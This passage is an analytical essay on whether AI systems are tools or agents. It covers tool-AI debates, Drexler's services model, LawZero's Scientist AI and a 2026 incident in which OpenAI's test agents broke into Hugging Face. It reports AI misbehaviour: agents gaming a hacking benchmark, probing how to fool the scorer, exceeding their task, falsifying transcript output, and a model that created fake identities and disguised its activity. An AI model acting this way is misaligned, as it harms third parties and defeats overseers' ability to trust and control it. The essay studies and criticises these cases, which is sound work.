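Developers also run many copies of a model on one project, which raises the question of whether the group is an agent in addition to its members. In *Group Agency* (2011), a book about human groups, Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that any agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would have them be, and the capacity to act on both. Their example is a robot that detects cylinders lying on their sides and stands them upright. They count a group as an agent if it meets these conditions as a whole, which requires its attitudes to be reasonably consistent.

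Majority voting does not guarantee consistency. Suppose three copies must decide whether to release a program, and all accept that they should release it if and only if it works and is secure.

| | Does it work? | Is it secure? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Copy 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each copy's views are consistent, but the majority holds that the program works, that it is secure, and that they should not release it. The problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always give complete and consistent answers if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, gives every member equal weight, and settles each question in the same way from the members' views on that question alone.

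A group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and deriving the answer to the third. It would then release the program, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes can differ from those of most of its members, and that we sometimes need to treat the group as an agent in its own right to understand what it does.

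Having the same weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for copies to form a group agent. A thousand copies that answer a thousand unrelated users have no common view or plan. A dozen copies have a much better claim to be a group agent if they keep a shared record of their findings, divide up a task and resolve contradictions before acting, and they could be copies of different models. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would probably still object, since they argue that Microsoft has no mental states because its employees' beliefs explain everything it does. That objection is strongest when one copy directs all the others, and weaker when the plan emerges from many contributions and no copy keeps track of the whole.

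## Can a highly capable AI remain a tool?

A tool AI answers questions or makes calculations on request and pursues no goals of its own in the world. People who worry about losing control of advanced AI have argued about the idea since 2012, and have often treated three questions as one. Could a tool be as capable as an agent? If so, would people build it and keep it a tool? Would it still be a tool if somebody ran it in a loop?

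### A map service for every problem

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a small charity concerned with the dangers of AI far more intelligent than people. The institute expected such an AI to have a utility function and to reshape the world to maximise it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that software doesn't usually work like that. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best. Users who don't like the route can change the settings or ignore it. A route's score doesn't depend on whether they follow it, so misleading them wouldn't raise the score.

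Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent differ in a single step. Both calculate which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. The tool then displays *A*, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, whereas the agent carries out *A*. Programmers can build the tool wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution, which Karnofsky thought was possible in nearly all modern software. He therefore expected advanced AI to be a tool by default. He also thought a tool would be much safer, because people could examine a plan before anyone acted on it.

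Karnofsky answered several objections, and *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his answers for discussion. Although gathering data is itself an action, a tool can work with the data it has and recommend collecting more. A tool that improves its own code need not become an agent, since programmers can stop the process after a set number of rounds. Some people might still build agents to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would probably ignore the institute's theories of safe goals too, so security measures were needed to stop them. He may be right, but then building a safe tool would not be enough.

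### Searching for a plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, had already argued that even an AI that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Good answers are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so something has to steer the search towards them. He gave a fuller reply in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Karnofsky had described his tool as a program that goes through all possible actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, and reports the best. Yudkowsky pointed out that even a map service doesn't try every route. It uses search shortcuts, and some of the fastest can return a route slightly worse than the best one.

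On harder problems, a planner relies mostly on shortcuts. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position of a Rubik's Cube needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve every position in at most 20. A planner that does better than people on such problems has to invent methods and write programs, as those researchers did, so the plan it reports depends on its methods as well as on the score the user asked for.

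Explaining the plan is also difficult. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and you ask why, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that should cure cancer, you may be unable to check that it will. You could require plans that people can understand, but then the planner may have to choose its explanations by their effect on people. Yudkowsky repeats a reader's example of how this could go wrong, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will certainly die soon, because it predicts that this will drive the patient to suicide, which it counts as getting rid of the disease at no cost.

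These are good reasons not to assume that a plan is safe because a system only displays it. They are weaker reasons to think that the planner has goals in the world, since a chess program searches hard for good moves whether or not anyone plays them. The patient's case depends on scoring an answer by what happens after the patient hears it. One can instead score each treatment by what would happen if the patient had it:

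score of a message *m* = E[*U* | the system gives message *m*]

score of a treatment *a* = E[*U* | the patient has treatment *a*]

Here E[*U* | …] is the expected utility under the stated condition. The first score rewards the system for frightening or flattering the patient whenever that works, while the second ignores how the patient reacts to the report. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, draws this distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and warns that competition may still favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing".

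### Why agents might win

Karnofsky became less confident in the tool approach. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he said he now took the risks of advanced AI more seriously, and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his reasons. Reinforcement learning seemed to make effective agents easier and faster to build than effective tools. Deep learning also made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers, which undermined the transparency he had counted on. He still thought the tool approach had potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

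The same year, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made two further arguments in the essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". One is economic. A tool has to wait for a person to approve and carry out each action, so whoever removes the person gains an advantage. If the person accounts for a share *h* of the time a job takes, and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

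1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times faster. Suppose a job takes an hour, six minutes of which a person spends approving the machine's proposals. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, the job still takes about six and a half minutes. A competitor who drops the approval step finishes in 32 seconds.

Yudkowsky had made a similar point about existing software. Computers reallocate memory without human approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought people mostly leave humans out of the process when consulting them is too burdensome or adds too little.

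Gwern also argues that agents will be better at thinking. A learning system can choose how long to work on a problem, what to look up, which examples to study and even how to design a better version of itself. If it learns to choose well, it should outperform a system that takes whatever it is given. Suppose a learner has to find the temperature at which a thermostat switches, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees. If it can choose which temperatures to test, it can start at 50 and halve the range each time, so ten tests narrow the range to about 0.1 degrees. Ten readings at random temperatures would leave a range of about 17 degrees on average, and the learner would need about 2,000 to do as well.

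Chai and Railton argue that agency is central to how AI systems can become more intelligent, because a system tests an expectation each time it acts. They note that AlphaZero's play improved as its developers removed human input.

However, a tool could recommend testing the thermostat at 50 degrees and leave the testing to a person. It would learn just as much from the same ten tests, but more slowly. For experiments like this, Gwern's second argument is largely the same as the first. Nobody could approve the millions of small choices inside a computation one by one, but a system can choose what to calculate next without any aim outside the calculation. It can also learn by acting and then stop acting. AlphaZero learned by playing, but the finished program could just display its preferred move.

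Much of the economic prediction has come true. In 2012, Gwern proposed drones as a test of whether people would let tools run themselves. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used weapons programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that these had killed anyone while operating without that link. Chai and Railton point out that driverless cars have to make decisions too quickly to consult anyone. They also cite a survey of 1,000 developers of business AI, 99% of whom were exploring or developing AI agents. Levine expects people who don't delegate to AI to lose out to those who do, even when nobody understands the system. For example, a trading program may beat human traders even though its creators can't explain why it is profitable.

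Developers have also found that it helps to let systems control their own thinking, and current language models can decide how long to reason and when to search for information or run a program. But these systems began as tools, which one would not have expected from Gwern's argument. The most general AI systems of the early 2020s got most of their abilities from predicting text and at first did little except answer questions, so a tool could be very capable, at least by the standards of the time. Developers then built agents out of these systems because people wanted them to do more.

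### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler suggests looking for general intelligence in a whole economy of AI services, including the service of developing new ones, rather than in a single machine. His main example is translation. A translation system might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends when it has translated the text. If its developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it will use its computing power for translating rather than for making plans for the world.

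Drexler thinks people find it hard to imagine a highly capable AI remaining a tool because learning and skill go together in humans. An AI system can learn and act separately, and it can pass on what it knows by copying. Developers can collect experience from many copies, train an improved version centrally, test it and release it as a fixed product. Even rapid progress in AI would not require an agent that rewrites itself, because research consists of tasks such as designing chips, writing benchmarks and improving training methods, none of which requires a system that can do everything.

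Competition matters less in Drexler's account than in Gwern's. Drexler accepts that the need for speed will push people to hand tactical decisions to AI, in markets and on battlefields. But he argues that strategic decisions have higher stakes and allow more time, and that people can evaluate advice on them. This distinction is useful, but it may not hold for long. If a company's AI systems make thousands of tactical decisions a day, those decisions can determine its strategy before anyone discusses it.

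Developers have followed only part of Drexler's picture. He expected services such as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design to be largely separate systems that call on one another, but a single language model can translate, prove theorems and write programs. As Drexler argued about translation, though, broad knowledge of these subjects doesn't show that a model has goals in any of them. He also allowed for agents as products, and an AI agent that repairs a program and then stops fits his account quite well.

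Drexler's claim that general-purpose agents would offer "no compelling value" has held up less well. Someone has to divide a project into tasks, choose services for them, and notice when the results don't fit together. People will pay to have this done, and a system that does it for many kinds of project looks a lot like the agent he considered unnecessary.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

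The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed another kind of tool in 2025, which they call Scientist AI. Their design had one part that generates theories to explain the data and another that answers questions by weighing the theories against one another. Suppose somebody asks how likely a software patch is to cause serious damage. If a theory with a probability of 90% puts the risk at 0.1%, and a rival theory with a probability of 10% puts it at 20%, the answer is

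0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209,

or about 2%. A cautious operator who accepts a risk of at most 1% would reject the patch, although the leading theory rates it as safe.

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop the idea. The premise is that a system can understand the world, however deeply, without having preferences about it. In the current design, a Predictor estimates probabilities, and a separate program called a scaffold takes any actions. *AI Safety* (2026) says that the scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, such as deploying a patch. The Predictor forecasts their consequences, and the operator can set rules that block an action if the forecast is bad enough.

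Two features of the training are meant to keep goals out of the Predictor. The first separates what people assert from what is true. If a manufacturer claims that a product is safe, the Predictor should learn that the manufacturer made the claim, and judge the product's safety from all the evidence. Otherwise, a system that learns from human writing might pick up the writers' biases and drives. The second is "consequence-invariant training", which never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its predictions. A system rewarded for calming investors could learn to give reassuring forecasts, but the Predictor has no such incentive.

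Consequence-invariant training seems almost designed to make the Predictor fail Kenton and colleagues' causal test for agents, because training would produce the same Predictor even if its answers had different effects on people.

In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a formal argument that the design is safe. The paper itself, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), groups possible Predictors into bands according to how well they fit the training data. Let *R* be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, and *C* a limit on how much the training process can increase that fraction. Under the paper's assumptions, at every step of training,

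P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous, and training could make dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the risk would be at most one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, and the argument depends on whether *R* is really that small. Bengio's team compares a dangerous Predictor to a needle in a haystack. A Predictor could steer events towards a harmful outcome only if many of its predictions were wrong in just the right way, and training gives no signal about which errors would help.

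This is a plausible reason to expect that few Predictors would manipulate people by accident. It is less reassuring if the training data include human writing, which is full of people who pursue goals by misleading others. Much therefore depends on how well the training separates assertions from facts. Developers would also have to follow the rule about consequences themselves. If they kept whichever version's forecasts had led to the best results for clients, they would be selecting for the effects of predictions, even if the training used no rewards.

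The 2026 work is a mathematical framework, and no one has yet shown that a Predictor trained this way can match the leading language models. The Predictor may lose some ability by not acting, for the reasons Gwern gave, but it can learn from records of people's experiments and recommend new ones.

### Does capability bring goals?

LawZero's design assumes that a system can become very capable without acquiring goals. An argument from coherence theorems seems to show that it can't. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best known of these theorems in the 1940s. It states that a person who meets four conditions when choosing between gambles chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The person must be able to compare any two gambles, and their preferences must not be circular. No outcome can be infinitely better or worse for them than another. And if they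 prefer one gamble to another, they must still prefer it when both are combined in the same way with a third.

An agent that breaks the conditions can lose money. Suppose an AI agent prefers a Thursday flight to a Wednesday one, a Friday flight to a Thursday one, and a Wednesday flight to a Friday one, and will pay £10 for each swap to a flight it prefers. It starts with a Wednesday ticket and swaps it for Thursday, then Friday, then Wednesday, which leaves it with the ticket it started with and £30 less.

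The next step in the argument is that training, competition or the system's own repairs will remove such weaknesses, so a highly capable AI will choose as if it were maximising a utility function. For most utility functions, money and computing power are useful and being switched off is a setback, so the AI will try to gain these resources and avoid shutdown. If this is right, a tool that becomes capable enough will turn into a dangerous agent.

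Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2018 that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take everything that happens to a system and everything it does, and define

*U* = 1 if each action is the one the system would take in that situation, and 0 otherwise.

A robot that only twitches maximises this function perfectly, as does a rock, and neither has any use for money. Every system therefore behaves as if maximising a utility function, so this description doesn't help us predict what a capable one will do. Karnofsky noted in 2012 that one could fit a utility function to Google Maps "as to any set of actions". Drexler likewise observes that trivial agents can easily satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

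Defenders of the argument can answer that they meant utility functions over outcomes, such as how much money there is or what the world looks like in ten years, rather than such odd functions. With that restriction, the theorem does have consequences, but the restriction assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. The agent with the tickets is worse off only if it, or its owner, would rather have the £30. Its loss gives a system that cares about money a reason to be consistent, but doesn't give a map service a reason to start caring about money. Karnofsky had a similar complaint about a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro. People often cited it to show that advanced AI would have certain goals, but it defined an AI from the start as something with goals.

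Consistency can also improve a system that has no preferences about the world. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 60% and no rain a probability of 60%. Anyone who bets on those figures would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for one worth £1 if it doesn't, losing 20p whatever the weather. The forecaster can fix this by making the probabilities add up to 100%, without preferring either outcome.

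Shah's reply leaves open the possibility that capable systems will have goals for some other reason. Developers may give them goals on purpose, because people want things done. LawZero also worries that training systems to imitate people and to achieve outcomes can make them goal-directed without anyone intending it. Capable systems need not have goals, but the easiest ways to build them may also give them goals.

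### Putting a tool in a loop

Karnofsky's tool differs from an agent by one step, so anyone who has the tool can build the agent by changing that step. A reader commenting on *Objection 2* imagined someone asking the tool for peace on earth and being told to press Enter to achieve it. A person still approves the plan, but their approval is worth little if they can't understand it. The change can be easy, since a program that carries out a language model's commands in a loop is enough to turn the model into an AI agent.

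Scientist AI includes a loop from the beginning. The scaffold has a goal and acts on it, so the system as a whole is an agent even if the Predictor is not. The advantage is that the part that evaluates a plan has no goal that depends on the plan going ahead. An agent that evaluates its own plans might overlook their dangers because it was trained to complete the task.

Yudkowsky's point about search applies here too. Suppose the Predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand. That sounds safe, but a scaffold that keeps revising its plan may submit a great many. If it submits 2,000 harmful plans, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

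1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 0.86.

This can happen without any intent to deceive if the scaffold simply keeps trying until something passes. An operator could reduce the risk by limiting the number of attempts and treating a long run of rejections as a warning.

Predictions can also change the events they are about. If a widely trusted Predictor gives a bank an 80% chance of collapse, customers may withdraw their money and cause the collapse. A forecast of 2% might have been just as accurate, because customers might then have left their money in the bank. Training that ignores consequences does not favor either forecast, but publishing either one affects the bank. The Predictor could instead forecast what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. Its answer would then not depend on how people react to it, but it may be wrong once people see it.

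LawZero can decide what to build around its own Predictor. But someone else who obtained a copy could write a scaffold that queries it for the action that would best achieve their goal, then carries out that action without checking whether it is safe.

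## Does "tool" or "agent" better describe the AI systems now in use?

People often argue over whether an AI system is a tool or an agent without saying what would settle the question. The words are more useful if each implies a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. A tool's behaviour should follow from its design and use, and it should stop or fail if it can't do the job. An agent should look for another way to get the same result, possibly one that nobody asked for.

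Tools and agents can both do things that nobody wants. A chainsaw can kick back and injure its user, but the kickback doesn't help cut down the tree. If a system is an agent, its unwanted actions should often make sense as ways of reaching its goal.

| | If it is a tool | If it is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the steps come from? | Its design and the user's instructions | It works them out as it goes |
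| What happens at an obstacle? | It stops, fails or reports an error | It tries other ways to reach the same goal |
| What are its unwanted effects like? | Accidents, or the results of misuse | Often useful for its goal |
| What if a step turns out to be useless? | It repeats the step if somebody uses it that way | It drops the step |

Some people use "tool" in a way that nothing an AI system does could prove wrong. The programmer Rich Hickey argued in October 2026 that language models are not tools, because nobody can wield them. Huahai (2026), in *AI Is a Tool. Using It Well Takes Skill*, replies that something can be a tool without being predictable and reliable, though those qualities make it a good one. On this view, a language model is still a tool even if it ignores instructions or does harm. A bad saw is still a saw, but if a system counts as a tool whatever it does, we learn from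 the label only that somebody uses it for their own purposes, not what it will do next.

### Translating, programming and shopping

The tool description works very well when somebody pastes a letter into a chatbot and asks for a French version. As Foster explains, a model in its basic form turns a prompt into a response and keeps nothing afterwards. If the letter contains a pun that doesn't work in French, the model may come up with a different one, which is arguably a new means to an end, but it makes one attempt and stops. If we say that the model wants to translate the letter, we can predict hardly anything more than if we just say that it translates letters.

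Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to add customer accounts to a website and checks on it a few times a day for a week. Cheong and colleagues point out that an agent adding a feature also decides how long to keep people's data, whether to write personal details into the logs, and whether a new page works with a screen reader. The engineer may approve the result without anyone having made these choices deliberately. The makers of ordinary software fix its default settings in advance, including those its users never think about. The AI agent settles such details while it works, and might settle them differently next time.

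Cheong and colleagues reviewed 33 philosophical papers on the ethics of AI agents and drew practical advice from them. They recommend that programmers decide which choices an agent must refer to a person, keep its changes small enough to review, and watch for changes to tests. The warning about tests would be odd for a compiler, but a system that is trying to get a program to pass might rewrite a test because that can be easier than fixing the fault it revealed.

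Huahai describes programming with a language model as skilled tool use, in which the programmer questions the model's explanations, inspects the code, tests a change, rejects it and asks for another. This description fits a programmer who works alongside the model well, but it fits less well the longer the system works alone. If the system makes 200 changes in a day and each takes five minutes to check, the programmer would need nearly 17 hours to check them all.

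Personal agents can also send emails and spend money. Suppose a user asks one to get two tickets for a sold-out concert. A tool would report that there are none left. An agent might pay a reseller three times the price, or email the user's friends to ask for spares, and the user might object to either. If the user instead names an item, a shop and a price, the descriptions "tool" and "agent" predict nearly the same behaviour. Levine observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do, a question nobody asks about a vending machine that drops the wrong drink.

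### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI let researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

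OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a piece of hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. The test's designers had not realised that some tasks were impossible because the assigned flaw could not lead to the flag. On 8 July, an agent with one of these impossible tasks found that it could leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and asked for help there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board.

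Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI was not checking how they had got it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. So they tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. When some found a way into Hugging Face's systems, others quickly joined in, and about 700 took part in total.

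Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning around the time they joined. An agent could have more than one reason. The researchers did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
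| To obtain shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned them the work, or they were sharing it out | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Levine writes that another AI agent supplied the goal of hacking the site, which may be how the others got the idea. Judging by the table, though, most joined because of what they hoped to find there, and only a quarter because of an assignment.

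All this is hard to explain as a malfunction. Rehak attributes surprising behaviour in digital systems, such as market crashes involving high-frequency trading programs, to error or complex randomness. But errors have no particular tendency to help a system reach its goal, and these agents tried many different methods, nearly all aimed at getting a passing score.

The best explanation also includes a false belief. An agent that wanted to pass and knew how OpenAI was scoring it would have submitted the flag on the first evening and left Hugging Face alone. The agents went much further because they were wrong about the scorer, like the delivery drone with the faulty map. Hardly anyone would have expected this from a description of their design and instructions that left out their goals and beliefs.

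Some agents weighed risks much as expected utility theory recommends. One had prepared an experiment on the scorer that would run after it submitted its answer. It judged that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%, so it cancelled it minutes before submitting. Other agents took such risks so that the rest could learn something. One of these hesitated because it still had a very large budget, then agreed under pressure to end its own attempt.

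Written reasoning doesn't always show what causes a system's behaviour. A stronger test, which experimenters also use on rats, is whether an agent stops doing something once it no longer serves the agent's purpose. The transcripts contain weak evidence of this. An agent that had organised much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems would let it replace the programs the agents had to attack. It seemed to lose interest when others found no connection, but its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

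An Anthropic model has behaved similarly to OpenAI's models. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model, Mythos 5, when it was still unreleased. The model created several fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

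### Was it only doing what it was told?

Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called the Hugging Face hack the first cyber attack "conceived, designed, and executed by AI". Many commentators thought this overstated the AI's role. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, as saying that the system had not gone rogue, because it did what somebody had asked, though it cheated to do so.

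Other critics are more concerned with who benefits from talk of rogue AI. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. She thinks attributing autonomy or intent to the models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while advertising the models' power. Eryk Salvaggio, in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, likewise worries about people who build and adopt AI systems and then blame the systems for the results. Klonick (2026) warns in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype pushes regulators towards the wrong remedies.

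The critics have a good case against OpenAI. People chose the tasks, the budgets and the shared package store. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails in the company's products would have identified the activity as unsafe. OpenAI also had a warning on 26 June, when agents gained administrator access to the package store. It paused some of its tests in early July to deal with the problem. It let the tests resume on 7 July, and the agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

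It is less clear how easily OpenAI could have prevented the break-in. Higgins (2026) points out in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that the METR investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigators could examine.

But an argument about who is responsible doesn't show that the agents behaved like tools. OpenAI asked them for a flag and never asked them to attack another company. Higgins writes that they coordinated because they were instructed to, but Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The investigators also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. A version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong describes an agent that refused to take part because it judged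 the activity malicious.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* grants that the AI was in some sense doing only what OpenAI had told it to, yet still calls it a misaligned AI that went rogue. "Rogue" is not a very helpful word because it suggests rebellion, and these agents were trying hard to do well in OpenAI's own test. Woodward is right about the agents' goal, and Toner is right about the means they used to pursue it.

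Calling something an agent also does not excuse whoever was in charge of it. If a tiger escapes from a zoo and attacks someone, the tiger is the agent of the attack, but the zoo is still liable. In common law countries, keepers of dangerous wild animals are generally liable even if they were not careless.

### How developers and computer scientists describe these systems

In its documents, OpenAI treats its models partly as dangerous equipment and partly as agents. The plan in its technical report includes stronger network protection, tighter confinement and regular security testing, all of which would make sense for equipment. It also includes monitoring the models' written reasoning and improving their alignment, which means training them to pursue the aims their developers intend. Ordinary equipment doesn't need such training. The company called the main model in the attack a "highly-persistent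 internal model", which describes how it pursues a goal.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, a document about the models and their testing, has a section on model welfare. That section discusses Claude only as a moral agent or a moral patient, meaning something whose interests matter morally. Fourie objects that this leaves out the kinds of agency that have nothing to do with morality.

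Neither company is neutral on this question, because a developer may want customers to think of its product as a capable agent and regulators to think of it as a tool.

In computer science, Foster argued in October 2026 that agency should become a basic concept of computing, like the file and the process (a running program). His slogan is "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An operating system can limit a process's memory or shut it down, but it cannot represent what the process is for or whether the result justifies continuing.

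Foster thinks engineers need to represent such things explicitly for AI agents. In his view, they should give an agent a budget for its goal, not just limit the resources a program may use. They should also work out which decisions most need a person's attention, instead of assuming that the person will issue each command. He argues that familiar failures, such as agents that run up huge costs or obey malicious text on a web page, result from the lack of such concepts and are not separate bugs.

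Budgets affected what the agents did in July. Agents running experiments on the scorer looked for volunteers with little budget left, since those volunteers had less to lose. An engineer who thought of each agent as an ordinary process would have had no reason to expect this. Foster's proposal doesn't depend on whether agents have minds, and he accepts that a trained model is a fixed mathematical function while people use it. He recommends a more useful description of long-running systems built on such models. The coding project and the break-in both support him, though a single translation can be described well enough without it.

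### Whom people blame

Critics such as Rehak say that calling AI systems agents diverts attention from the organisations that build and use them. Experiments on how people assign responsibility partly test this claim. For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), Carro and Lagnado asked British and American adults to read a short story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. The participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much the user and the AI each caused the losses and deserved blame.

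In one experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions of a story about an AI. In the first, the user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. In the second, the user only told it to make money, and the AI decided to hack. In the third, the AI also decided for itself to seek money, as a way of gaining influence.

| Who chose the goal and the means? | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
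|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose both | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI the means | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

People saw the AI as the main cause once it chose the means. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. The version in which the AI chose only the means is closest to what happened at Hugging Face, where OpenAI set the goal and the agents decided to attack.

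Participants judged a human more severely than an AI for the same conduct. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack, participants rated the person about 92 as a cause and the AI about 25.

Another experiment included the company that had developed the AI in its story. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the company had failed to carry out security tests. Participants rated the company about as much of a cause as the AI. Mentioning the company hardly affected their ratings of the AI, but lowered their ratings of the user. This is evidence against the idea that people who see an AI as a cause will overlook its developer. However, the story told participants exactly what the developer had done wrong, whereas Khlaaf complains that coverage of real incidents distracts people from such failures.

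The way an AI is described can still affect how much people blame its user. In the last experiment, the story divided the AI into a language model, which planned the hack, and an "agentic tool", which carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, the user's average rating as a cause was 25, compared with 51 when the story presented the AI as one system. The user's blame rating fell from 50 to 28, although the user had given the same instruction. This seems to be because there were more parties to blame.

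None of the experiments compared the words "tool" and "agent" for the same system doing the same thing, so the effect of choosing one word over the other remains unknown, though such an experiment would be easy to run.

### Representatives, companies and employees

If a personal agent is a tool, a bad purchase is probably either the user's mistake or a defect in the product. Comparing the agent to a human representative raises other questions. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. May the agent use any website? Must it report back or ask for consent, and how often? May it pass some of the work to other agents? The law of agency and the economics of delegation have long dealt with such problems, because employers and investors also rely on people who know more than they do and may not be loyal.

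Kolt doubts that the usual solutions will work for AI. An employer can offer a representative a commission, watch what they do, or take them to court if they are dishonest. It is harder to monitor or penalise systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no person could match. The July investigation supports the point about monitoring. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of computing over six days, and still had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable. They also found that the agents had falsified some of the output in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases they noticed were small tests.

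Software is not an agent in the legal sense, but the comparison with human representatives helps users see what they need to settle before handing over a bank card, such as how much the system may spend without asking.

Fourie asks whether the law should go further and treat some AI systems as legal agents. He distinguishes moral from legal agency, individual from collective agency, and human from non-human agency, which gives eight combinations. A company, for example, is a collective, non-human legal agent because it can sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Legal agency also differs from having legal rights, since a newborn baby has rights but can't sign a contract.

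A law could therefore give an AI system legal agency without implying that it is a moral agent. Fourie thinks any AI is unlikely to be a moral agent, but he suggests considering legal agency for highly capable systems whose behaviour nobody can trace to a particular human decision. Developers and the organisations that use the systems would remain responsible, and the AI's legal agency would be in addition to their responsibility.

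Separating the legal question from the moral one is helpful, but the case for the extra layer is weaker. The law can make a zoo pay for harm done by its escaped tiger without tracing the escape to anyone's decision, and it could do the same for an AI developer. How to penalise an AI system is also unclear. Fourie compares it to an employee, who remains a separate legal agent while working for a company. Unlike an employee, though, an AI agent has no savings or freedom to lose except what somebody gives it, so a fine would fall on its owner or on nobody. Companies already use subsidiaries to limit their liability, and an AI system with its own legal status could serve the same purpose, as critics of the word "agent" fear.

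### Can one system be both?

Mine-clearing teams use trained rats to sniff out explosives. A rat can be both a tool, because of what the team uses it for, and an agent, because of how it behaves: it searches, gets distracted and looks for food. The same goes for an AI agent that repairs software for a company. Rehak would disagree, because he thinks agency requires an intention of one's own and a conscious decision. That is much stricter than requiring the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and it would probably exclude the rats' more habitual movements too.

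The answer can also depend on which part of a system one means. The same language model can translate a letter for one user and choose every step of a week-long project for another. An AI agent working on that project may itself use a second model as a tool, for example to translate a document.

Owners who treat a system as a tool will ask whether it works and who is allowed to use it. If they treat it as an agent, they will also ask what it might do when the obvious way to its goal is blocked. OpenAI needed to ask all three questions about the agents it tested in July, because some had tasks they could not complete honestly.
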